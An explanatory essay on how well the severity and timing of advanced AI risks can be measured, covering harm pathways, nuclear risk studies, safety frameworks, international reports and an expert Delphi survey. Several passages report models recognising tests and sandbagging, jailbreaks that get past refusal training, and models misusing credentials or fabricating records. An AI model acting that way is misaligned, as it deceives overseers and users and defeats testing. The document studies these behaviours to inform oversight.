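# How well can the severity and timing of advanced AI risks be measured?

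## What measuring an AI risk involves

Assessing the risks of advanced AI means estimating how much harm the most capable AI systems could do, how probable that harm is, and how soon it could come. These are general-purpose systems that write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, sorts the dangers into malicious use (such as scams, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons), malfunctions (from unreliable answers to people losing control of a system) and systemic effects, such as those on jobs. Some of these harms already occur. For those that never have, governments and companies must still choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting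 until action may come too late, which the report calls the evidence dilemma.

Severity is how much harm results if a risk materialises, measured in deaths, money or damage to institutions. Likelihood is the probability that harm of a given severity occurs within a stated period. The period has to be stated because a 1% chance each year adds up to a chance of nearly 10% over a decade.

### Risk as a distribution

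Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) defines a risk by three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each set of answers describes one scenario, and the risk is the whole set of scenarios. An analyst can plot this set as a curve showing, for every level of harm *x*, the probability that harm of at least *x* occurs within a given period.

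The usual shortcut is to multiply each scenario's probability by its harm and add up the results, which gives the average harm. Two hypothetical hazards illustrate what this average leaves out.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | 10 people die every year | Each year brings a 1-in-1,000 chance of an event that kills 10,000 |
| Average deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of 1,000 or more deaths in a given year | None | 1 in 1,000 |
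| Most likely record after ten years | 100 deaths | No deaths (99% chance) |

The average is correct for both hazards, but TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* points out that it gives no insight into how large the probability and the consequences are. The bottom row shows a problem for measuring AI risk. An observer should expect ten years without a death from either hazard B or a harmless technology, so such a record does very little to distinguish them.

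Catastrophic harm is harm above a chosen severity threshold. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from an event, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Studies may use different thresholds, so readers can interpret a "probability of catastrophe" only if they know its threshold and the period it covers.

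### From capability to damage

A harm pathway is the chain of steps from what an AI system can do to damage in the world. One much-discussed example concerns a novice who wants to build a chemical or biological weapon. Holden Karnofsky works through it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), and the chain has five links:

1. **Capability.** The model can act as a substitute for an expert adviser on weapons production.
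2. **Access.** The novice can use that ability, either through a public product or through a stolen or published copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
3. **An actor or a malfunction.** Somebody wants to do harm and tries. In other pathways nobody does, and the system itself goes wrong.
4. **Failed safeguards.** The developer trained the model to refuse, but the novice finds a "jailbreak", a pattern of dialogue that gets round the refusals, and no other barrier stops the attempt.
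5. **Damage.** The weapon works, and people die.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal to calculate risk by multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if somebody misuses it. Suppose, for illustration, that the three values are 0.9, 0.01 and 0.05. The product is 0.00045, or about 1 in 2,200. If testers then prove that the capability exists, the first value rises to 1 and the product rises to 1 in 2,000. If the guess about misuse was too low by a factor of ten, the product rises tenfold. So once a capability is likely to exist, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about misuse and harm.

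Most tests measure only the first link, a model's capabilities. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", and they regard benchmark scores as useful mainly for showing whether a capability exists. Tests that cover later links are more expensive. Karnofsky's ideal experiment would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment and an AI model, ask them to make and release a real weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. The difference between the groups is called uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. That experiment is too dangerous to run, but researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in, which is slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, evaluators mostly asked models chemistry and biology questions instead.

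Those question sets are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, while a model that passes may or may not be one. The tests could therefore offer reassurance only while models failed them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing beforehand could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is a weaker finding than "the model helps novices", and people reporting it can easily confuse the two.

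Results can also mislead about the first link. A model may show an ability only after somebody prompts it differently, trains it a little further or gives it more tools. It may also seem to have an ability that it lacks because it has memorised similar tasks. Some models now distinguish tests from real use, which is one source of the evaluation gap between how a model performs in tests and how it behaves outside them.

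### Four dates

"When will AI become dangerous?" has at least four answers, since the links of the pathway need not fall into place together.

The earliest date is usually when a capability first exists, meaning that some model can do the task with the right prompting and tools. People may not notice at the time. Deployment, when a developer puts the model into use, is easy to date if the release is public. The first harm comes next, and investigators can date it only if they learn of it and can trace it to AI. The last date is when the harm becomes large enough to pass the study's severity threshold.

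The gaps between these dates can be long. By 1975 the United States had about 50 commercial nuclear plants and had accumulated some 200 reactor-years of operation without a core melting, but in 1979 the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. For AI, the dates already differ from one risk to the next. Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real cyberattacks. Deployment has therefore already happened in that field, and the first harm probably has too, but neither establishes when a very large attack would occur.

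A thief who copies a model's weights from a developer's servers could do harm before the developer releases the model, or even if the developer never does. A forecast of when a capability will arrive gives, at best, the earliest date for the damage. A reader who treats that as the date of the damage assumes that access, motive and the failure of safeguards will all follow immediately.

### What nuclear engineers had to work with

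Other industries have quantified the risk of disasters that had not yet happened. The best-known attempt is the *Reactor Safety Study*. The US Atomic Energy Commission began it, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it in 1975. No commercial American plant had yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity, so the risks had to be "estimated, rather than measured". Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work, which took 60 people and three years.

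The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches forward at each safety system, depending on whether it works. Each route is a possible accident, and the probabilities along it determine how likely that accident is.

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as the failure of the emergency cooling, and traces it back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. With failure rates for pumps, valves and operators, engineers can calculate how often they should expect a whole system to fail, even if they have never seen it fail.

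The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It then combined possible radioactive releases with weather and population data to produce a distribution of the kind described above. For one plant in one year, the estimated chance of an accident causing at least 10 deaths within a short time was about 1 in 3 million. The chance was about 1 in 10 million for at least 100 such deaths and 1 in 100 million for at least 1,000.

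Several things made this possible, and AI lacks most of them. The first is a record of small failures. Rasmussen's team had no reactor disasters to count, but it could count plenty of broken valves. Developers of large AI models have no comparable record for a model's parts, because an automated fitting process produces the model's behaviour and no blueprint assigns a function and a failure rate to each part. Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree for AI that begins with the release of a model good at phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords). The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. Such a tree is easy to draw, but the probabilities for its branches are missing.

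Insurers price ordinary risks from long records of claims, but they have the same problem with computer crime, which is probably the risk they cover that most resembles AI misuse. Touzet and colleagues cite a 2020 review that found a serious lack of data on rare but costly attacks. Many organisations do not publish their breaches, and attackers change their methods in response to new defences, so old data goes out of date.

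Nuclear engineers also had a bounded problem. A large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt, and physics limits the ways fuel can melt. The team could not prove that it had found every accident sequence, but it had good reason to think it had missed nothing important. Serious harm from general-purpose AI does not depend on any one such event. People use these systems for almost anything, in settings that the developers do not control, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can list in advance the ways they might fail.

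AI risks are also hard to measure because the systems keep changing. The NRC study modeled two particular plants and called it inappropriate to extend the results beyond 100 reactors and about five years, because designs would improve. AI systems change a great deal in five years. Even a model that stays the same can gain abilities when users attach new tools to it.

The nuclear study left sabotage out of its figures because the team found no convincing way to estimate the probability of deliberate attacks "directed at any target". Deliberate misuse is a large part of what people want to estimate for AI, and the nuclear study provides no method for doing so.

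The nuclear figures were disputed even as estimates of reactor risk. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a 2011 article by NRC historian Tom Wellock, describes how critics attacked the study's calculations. An outside committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the "soothing tones" of a summary that ignored the uncertainty. The NRC disavowed the summary. Two months later, the Three Mile Island accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The study's account of how accidents could happen held up better than the reputation of its numbers. This is somewhat encouraging for researchers building quantitative models of AI risk, because mapping a pathway to harm can expose its weak points before anyone trusts the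 probabilities.

### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

A developer who cannot estimate when a danger will arrive or how likely it is can still decide in advance how to respond. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. This promise is an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if they are not ready.

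In Karnofsky's example, the "if" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Because tests are imprecise, a careful developer leaves a buffer by acting when results suggest that the model is near the threshold.

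The appeal is partly political, because people who expect the capability within a year and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same text. The sceptics expect to have to do little beyond running the tests. Karnofsky is an advocate of the idea, which he helped develop in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt, but this argument does not depend on his authority.

AI companies set out how they will handle severe risks in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which they revise often. The wording of the early versions varied a good deal. As of 2024, OpenAI's policy barred deployment of any model that still rated "high" on a tracked risk after safeguards, and barred further development of any that still rated "critical". Google DeepMind named its critical capability levels but left the matching safeguards to case-by-case judgement.

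An if-then commitment avoids the need for the missing probabilities. However, its trigger is tied to the first step in the harm pathway, so crossing it does not show how likely or severe the harm is, or whether the chosen safeguards are proportionate. Many triggers are also vague. Jackson and colleagues single out the phrase "meaningful uplift", which identifies the right concern but gives no quantity that an outsider could check.

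### Promised, carried out, shown to work

A mitigation is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. Three levels of adoption tend to get merged in headlines: promising a measure, putting it in place, and testing whether it works. For example, a landlord can promise to fit a smoke alarm and then fit it, but the alarm may still have a flat battery. Someone can find out whether it wakes the tenants by setting it off at night with the bedroom doors closed.

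In 2024, by Karnofsky's count, sixteen AI companies had announced that they intended to write safety frameworks, and three had published relatively detailed ones. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated theirs in 2025. These are counts of what companies have promised to do. A published framework is a better promise than an announced one because it is specific enough for others to hold the company to it, but publishing it doesn't show that the company has put the safeguards in place.

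Refusal training illustrates the difference between the other two levels, carrying out a measure and showing that it works. By 2024, developers generally trained the models of most concern to refuse dangerous requests, so they had carried out the measure. A team at the UK AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, then showed that it could easily jailbreak the models available at the time. To show that such a safeguard works, a developer needs skilled outsiders to try hard to break it and fail, and needs to repeat the test whenever the model or the methods of attack change.

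## What international assessments say cannot yet be measured

Several international bodies have tried to describe what scientists know about the risks of AI and what they don't yet know. The most detailed attempt is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. The project began at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared body of evidence on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Reviewers from AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, commented on the draft, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text.

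International assessments make no policy recommendations. Their contributors disagree about how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate, and the findings are meant to be usable by governments with different values. A recommendation would also need a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which evidence alone cannot supply. As a result, governments cannot learn from these assessments how strong the evidence has to be before they should act.

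The second edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems, and drops several subjects of the first, such as bias, privacy and copyright. It focuses on these risks because scientific understanding of them is thinnest, so some of the gaps in knowledge it reports result from that choice of scope. Still, it concludes that systematic data on how common and how severe the harms are remains limited for most of these risks. Timing is no clearer, since progress could plausibly have stalled or sped up dramatically by 2030, according to the report.

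### Four kinds of obstacle

Bengio and colleagues describe ten challenges and group them into four categories.

The first obstacle to measurement is incomplete scientific understanding of AI models. Developers train a model on a mathematical objective that captures only part of what they want. For example, they may train it to predict the next word when they want it to give people accurate and helpful information. The model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Engineers in older safety-critical industries must often show that a system meets a numerical standard of reliability, but nobody can yet do this for an AI model's harmful behaviour.

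The next category is information asymmetry. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, but outsiders do not. For example, researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, but an outsider who cannot see the data cannot check whether a company filtered it. Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure. Outsiders cannot build a comparable model to study instead, because a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than anything the public can use.

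The third category is market failures. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, such as victims of fake intimate images. Courts may struggle to assign liability because a harm is hard to trace to one design choice and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders and users. These failures affect measurement as well as safety, because companies have little reason to measure harms they do not pay for.

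Finally, AI systems cross borders, and the best ones improve from month to month, while major laws take years to pass. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. These rules may miss systems they were meant to cover, because developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computation when it answers. A handful of models also underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model could cause failures in many places at once. Severity estimates that treat those failures as independent will understate the chance of a very bad outcome.

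The second category is probably the easiest to change by law. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety disclosures, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues consider them too recent to judge.

### Why test scores predict real use poorly

The evaluation gap between test results and real use belongs to the first category. Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for it.

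Many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. For instance, a model may be able to answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using shortcuts, which inflates its score. Outsiders often cannot judge a test's quality because they cannot see its data or procedures. A realistic test of a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous, because it may involve asking the model to do part of the work of making a weapon.

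Even a sound benchmark can miss what happens in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. A model that originally made such errors in 10% of its answers, for example, would now make them in 20% to 40%. Yet the altered models' benchmark scores stayed similar to those of the original models.

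The researchers created this fault on purpose, so the study does not establish how common it is in commercial products. But developers do adjust the tone of their products, and the result is a good reason to repeat safety tests after changes that look cosmetic. In a second study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark scores also gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

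The last reason is that testers cannot foresee every way a model might fail. Researchers have got past a model's safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. A tester who had tried only the present tense would have recorded a refusal and missed this failure.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the gap harder to close. The model may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility that a model would do this to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring.

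The usual way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions a test in the reasoning it writes before answering. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. OpenAI has also found that o3, one of its reasoning models, and newer models came to think more about grading and oversight during some training aimed at raising their capabilities. The increase appeared in safety tests, capability tests and games. It seems to be a side effect of making models more capable, so developers cannot avoid it just by not teaching models to think about these things. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), by one researcher from Apollo and one from OpenAI, states that awareness of being in a test has already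 influenced the results of some safety tests.

Newer figures are much higher, but they come from different models and tests, so they do not continue the earlier rise from 2% to 20.6%. In November 2026 Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of six OpenAI models in a safety test and in real use. The test examined whether a model respects warnings it meets during a task, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and wrongly did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

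All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better when tested. Models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain part of this difference. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected them in 61.3% of attempts. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, the rate fell to 22.8%, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

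OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports that the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore still help rank the models, although it gave the wrong rate for each. A ranking is of limited use for estimating risk, because a capability threshold, or an estimate of how often a model will cause harm, also depends on the level.

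Counting how often models say they are being tested probably underestimates how often they recognise tests, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Kumari reports that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

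More realistic tests help for a while, but OpenAI points out that a newer model may easily recognise a test environment that seemed realistic to an older one. Testers then have to rebuild the environment, and can no longer compare the new model's score directly with the old one's. Some testers now examine whether models recognise a test alongside the behaviour they are interested in. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also studied how well the models could distinguish a test from real deployment, because a finding of no sabotage would be hard to interpret without that information.

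OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by monitoring real use and by running AI "auditors", which search for situations that make a model misbehave. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user. They can find failures that ordinary use would rarely reveal. But because they deliberately seek out such situations, their findings show that a failure is possible and give little evidence of how often it would happen.

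### The gaps, risk by risk

The obstacles affect different risks to different degrees. A gap may exist because nobody has collected the data, nobody has a method that would answer the question, or the people who hold the information do not share it. Bengio and colleagues do not sort the gaps this way, so the last column below is an interpretation of their findings.

| Risk | Evidence so far | What is missing | Kind of gap |
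|---|---|---|---|
| Crime using AI-generated content | Many documented scams, frauds, cases of blackmail and fake intimate images | How common and how severe these harms are overall | Data |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing; real use exists but is not widespread | How much real campaigns change what people believe and do | Method and data |
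| Cyberattacks | An AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition; criminals and state-associated groups use AI | Whether attackers or defenders gain more | Method, and access to companies' records of misuse |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can provide expert-level laboratory instructions | How far the need for materials and equipment still holds people back | Method, because a direct test would be too dangerous |
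| Loss of control | Up to late 2025, systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas | Tests that stay reliable when a model recognises them | Method, and access to companies' internal systems |
| Labour market | No effect on overall employment; some signs of lower demand for early-career workers in exposed jobs such as writing | How large the eventual effect will be | Data over a longer period |
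| Human autonomy | Early signs that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking; more loneliness among a small share of users of AI companions | Whether these changes last | Data that follows the same people over time |

Gaps in data are, in principle, the easiest to close. Police forces could record whether a fraud involved AI, and statistical offices already track employment. Even with better data, researchers would need to separate cause from correlation. For example, users of AI companions may be lonelier than other people because lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion.

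Researchers mainly lack a method for measuring the risks of biological weapons and loss of control, perhaps the two risks in the table with the greatest potential severity. More results from existing tests would not help much if those tests cannot measure the risk. Access to companies' models also matters for both, but an outsider with full access would still have to deal with models that recognise the test.

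The finding on loss of control has probably aged the most, since it rests on evidence published before December 2025. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) called control-undermining behaviour "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and treated it as an early warning of loss-of-control scenarios. On cyber risk, it reported that new models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. This increase does not measure damage, because defenders can use the same discoveries to repair the software.

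### What the UN panel and the Singapore Consensus add

Information on safeguards is about as scarce as information on harms. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well companies' risk management works in practice, and a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to tell how consistently companies apply it. Before a release, the developer decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, and there is no established way for anyone else to validate that decision.

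The same problem affects societal resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Funding for this work is small compared with investment in AI. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems total at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes resilience, but resilience's share is not clear from that total. Bengio and colleagues add that funders cannot easily design targeted measures without knowing which risks are most likely or most serious. Poor measurement of severity is therefore one reason safeguards are slow to develop.

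Two later assessments reach similar conclusions from different starting points. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* appeared in July 2026, just before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on governing AI. It warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The UN General Assembly had set up the panel the year before, with 40 experts from every region. The panel has a broader remit than Bengio's team, and its findings cover human rights, culture, child safety and the environment as well as security and the economy. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN summary of the findings, notes that the companies developing AI carry out many of the safety assessments themselves, and that the panel wants stronger independent evaluation.

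The *Singapore Consensus*, which came out of a meeting in May 2026, has a narrower purpose. It lists the research that its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries consider most urgent. Several items would fill gaps in the table above. Casper and Mindermann call for studies of how much models help would-be attackers, and for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. They want tests that still work when a model can recognise them. They propose real-world trials with a gradual rollout, as in medicine, to measure effects on mental health. They also point out that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, so people may struggle to verify the oversight.

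The *Singapore Consensus* goes further than the other two on adoption. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Their clearest example is child sexual abuse imagery, where the science of prevention is comparatively mature and the main obstacles are the lack of common standards, slow adoption and safeguards that users can remove. If they are right, some harms continue largely for reasons other than missing evidence.

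Many of the same people worked on the three assessments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, though the findings may still be right. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa and sits on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus*. Casper and Mindermann both worked on Bengio's report, and one of its lead writers, Stephen Clare, contributed to theirs.

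Annual assessments are also hard to keep current. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio's team published an interim update in October 2025, between its two editions, and argued that a single yearly report could not keep up with the pace of change. The UN panel plans to publish short briefs on fast-moving subjects and to release its next annual report in time for a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

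### Does the evidence dilemma justify too much?

Both the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and Bengio's team describe an evidence dilemma. The panel stresses the danger of waiting, because clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. Bengio's team adds that a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures.

A sceptic can object that this reasoning would justify acting on any harm that somebody fears. Anyone can claim that proof will arrive too late, and the claim sounds more urgent the less evidence there is. Evaluation awareness makes the objection stronger. If a model fails a safety test, people conclude that it is dangerous, and if it passes, they can say that it recognised the test, so no result could change the mind of someone who argues this way.

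The objection works against a version of the dilemma that mentions only the danger of waiting. The two-sided version also includes the danger of acting too early, so it does not favor either choice. To decide, a government has to consider, for the particular harm, how soon evidence would arrive compared with the damage, whether the damage could be undone, and how hard the proposed measure would be to reverse.

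The answers differ considerably from one risk to another. Employment figures come out regularly, and if jobs disappear gradually, governments will have time to respond, so fear alone is a weak reason for drastic action. Early action against biological attacks is easier to defend because an attack might come without a smaller warning event, the deaths would be irreversible, and researchers can test parts of the pathway with harmless materials. Sceptics have their best case on loss of control, where the possible harm is extreme but more of the argument depends on laboratory experiments and theory. People who want costly measures against it should say which pathway they have in mind and what evidence would make them less worried.

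Researchers can obtain some of that evidence. Hsu and Arnesen compared test results with real use and measured how inaccurate one test was. The models behaved better in real use than in the test. Researchers can therefore sometimes check the claim that a model may be hiding something, but only for behaviour common enough to appear in ordinary use. This excludes the rare failures that would matter most.

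Measures that produce evidence, such as incident reporting and independent testing, are the easiest to justify under the dilemma. They have drawbacks, but they are useful whether or not the feared harm is real, and a government can drop them later. Deciding whether to delay a powerful model for months is much harder, because it requires at least a rough estimate of how severe and how likely the harm would be. When no such estimate is available from records or experiments, the usual substitute is to ask experts.

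## Asking 272 experts how severe each risk is

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting probability judgements from specialists. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to compare 24 AI risks, from unfair discrimination to weapons. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each risk might cause by 2030, who was most vulnerable to it and who was responsible for dealing with it.

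The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Members of a panel answer the same questions separately and anonymously. The organisers then show everyone how the group answered and what reasons people gave, and ask again. Anonymity keeps a famous professor's opinion from carrying extra weight, and repeating the questions lets people correct a misunderstanding or take up an argument they had missed. However, a Delphi study can only pool what its members already know and believe, because it makes no new observations of the world.

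### The panel and the questions

Experts could join if they had worked for at least two years in a relevant job or had made at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The organisers invited 826 people by direct email or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form.

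The first round took place in September 2025. In the October and November rounds, the experts saw the group's earlier answers and comments and could revise their own ratings. The survey form already contained each person's previous answers, which saved effort but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

Experts rated the severity of only those risks they claimed expertise in, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems' lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those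 risks.

The team adapted the five levels from existing scales of AI harm. Three of the ten types of harm look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
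| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other seven types are infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, discrimination, violations of civil rights and violations of privacy. Harm can count as catastrophic if it reaches the top level in only one of the ten types.

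MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, includes an example of how the team turns an expert's points into a single score. Suppose an expert gives 20 points to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 30 to substantial, 15 to severe and 5 to catastrophic. The expected severity is the average level, weighted by those points:

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

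The same expert sees a 50% chance of harm that is substantial or worse, which is the sum of the last three shares.

Like average deaths per year, this score can hide the worst outcomes. An expert who put 45 points on minor harm, 55 on substantial harm and none on catastrophe would also score 2.55. The score also treats every step on the scale as equal, although the financial thresholds rise at least a hundredfold from each level to the next. In the original example, the 5 points on catastrophe account for more than 99% of the expected loss if each level is counted at its lowest dollar value. The probability of the top level is therefore more useful than the expected severity to readers who care mainly about disasters.

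### What the panel answered

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The five risks with the highest expected severity were:

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
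| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system pursuing the wrong goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate attacks by people using AI. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries releasing unsafe systems because they are racing one another.

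The intervals show how much an average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far it is from the truth, since a whole panel can share a mistake. Even so, they are wide enough that the order of the top five is unimportant. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so the count of 18 is less certain than it looks. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level and acknowledge that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it.

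With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed above 5%. The rating for one of them, harm to AI systems themselves, is hard to interpret because the scale has no column for such harm. The team left this risk out of the main charts after experts struggled to apply the scale to it.

The drop from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is a weak estimate of how well safeguards work. The experts received a one-sentence description of the mitigations, so one may have imagined strict licensing while another imagined a few more tests. Risks with higher initial estimates also had more room to drop. Nobody asked the panel which specific measures would work.

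### Did discussion bring the experts closer together?

Saeri and colleagues report the final answers but not how much those answers changed between rounds, which is part of what a Delphi study can reveal. The last round should be better than the first if people changed their minds after reading a good argument, but if they drifted toward the group's average to avoid standing out, the added agreement would be weak evidence of better answers.

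In their final answers, the experts' expected severities clustered around "substantial", but they still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. This disagreement was larger for risks without a historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, than for risks with one, such as cybercrime.

The range of comments on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's) included two positions so different that an average would describe neither. One expert expected that by 2030 leading models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own, enough to sustain attacks on critical infrastructure. The other did not think that any AI tool could yet create its own goals.

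A few high answers can also raise an average a lot. If nine experts say 5% and the tenth says 80%, the average is 12.5%, more than twice what nine of them said. When opinion is split this way, a reader would learn more from the median, the middle answer, than from the average alone.

### Deaths and dollars on one scale

The experts had to put very different harms on one scale, and its thresholds for deaths and financial losses do not match well. Government agencies often assign a dollar value to preventing a death when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023. At that value, a million deaths correspond to $13.2 trillion, which is 132 times the $100 billion financial threshold for catastrophe. That threshold corresponds to about 7,600 deaths.

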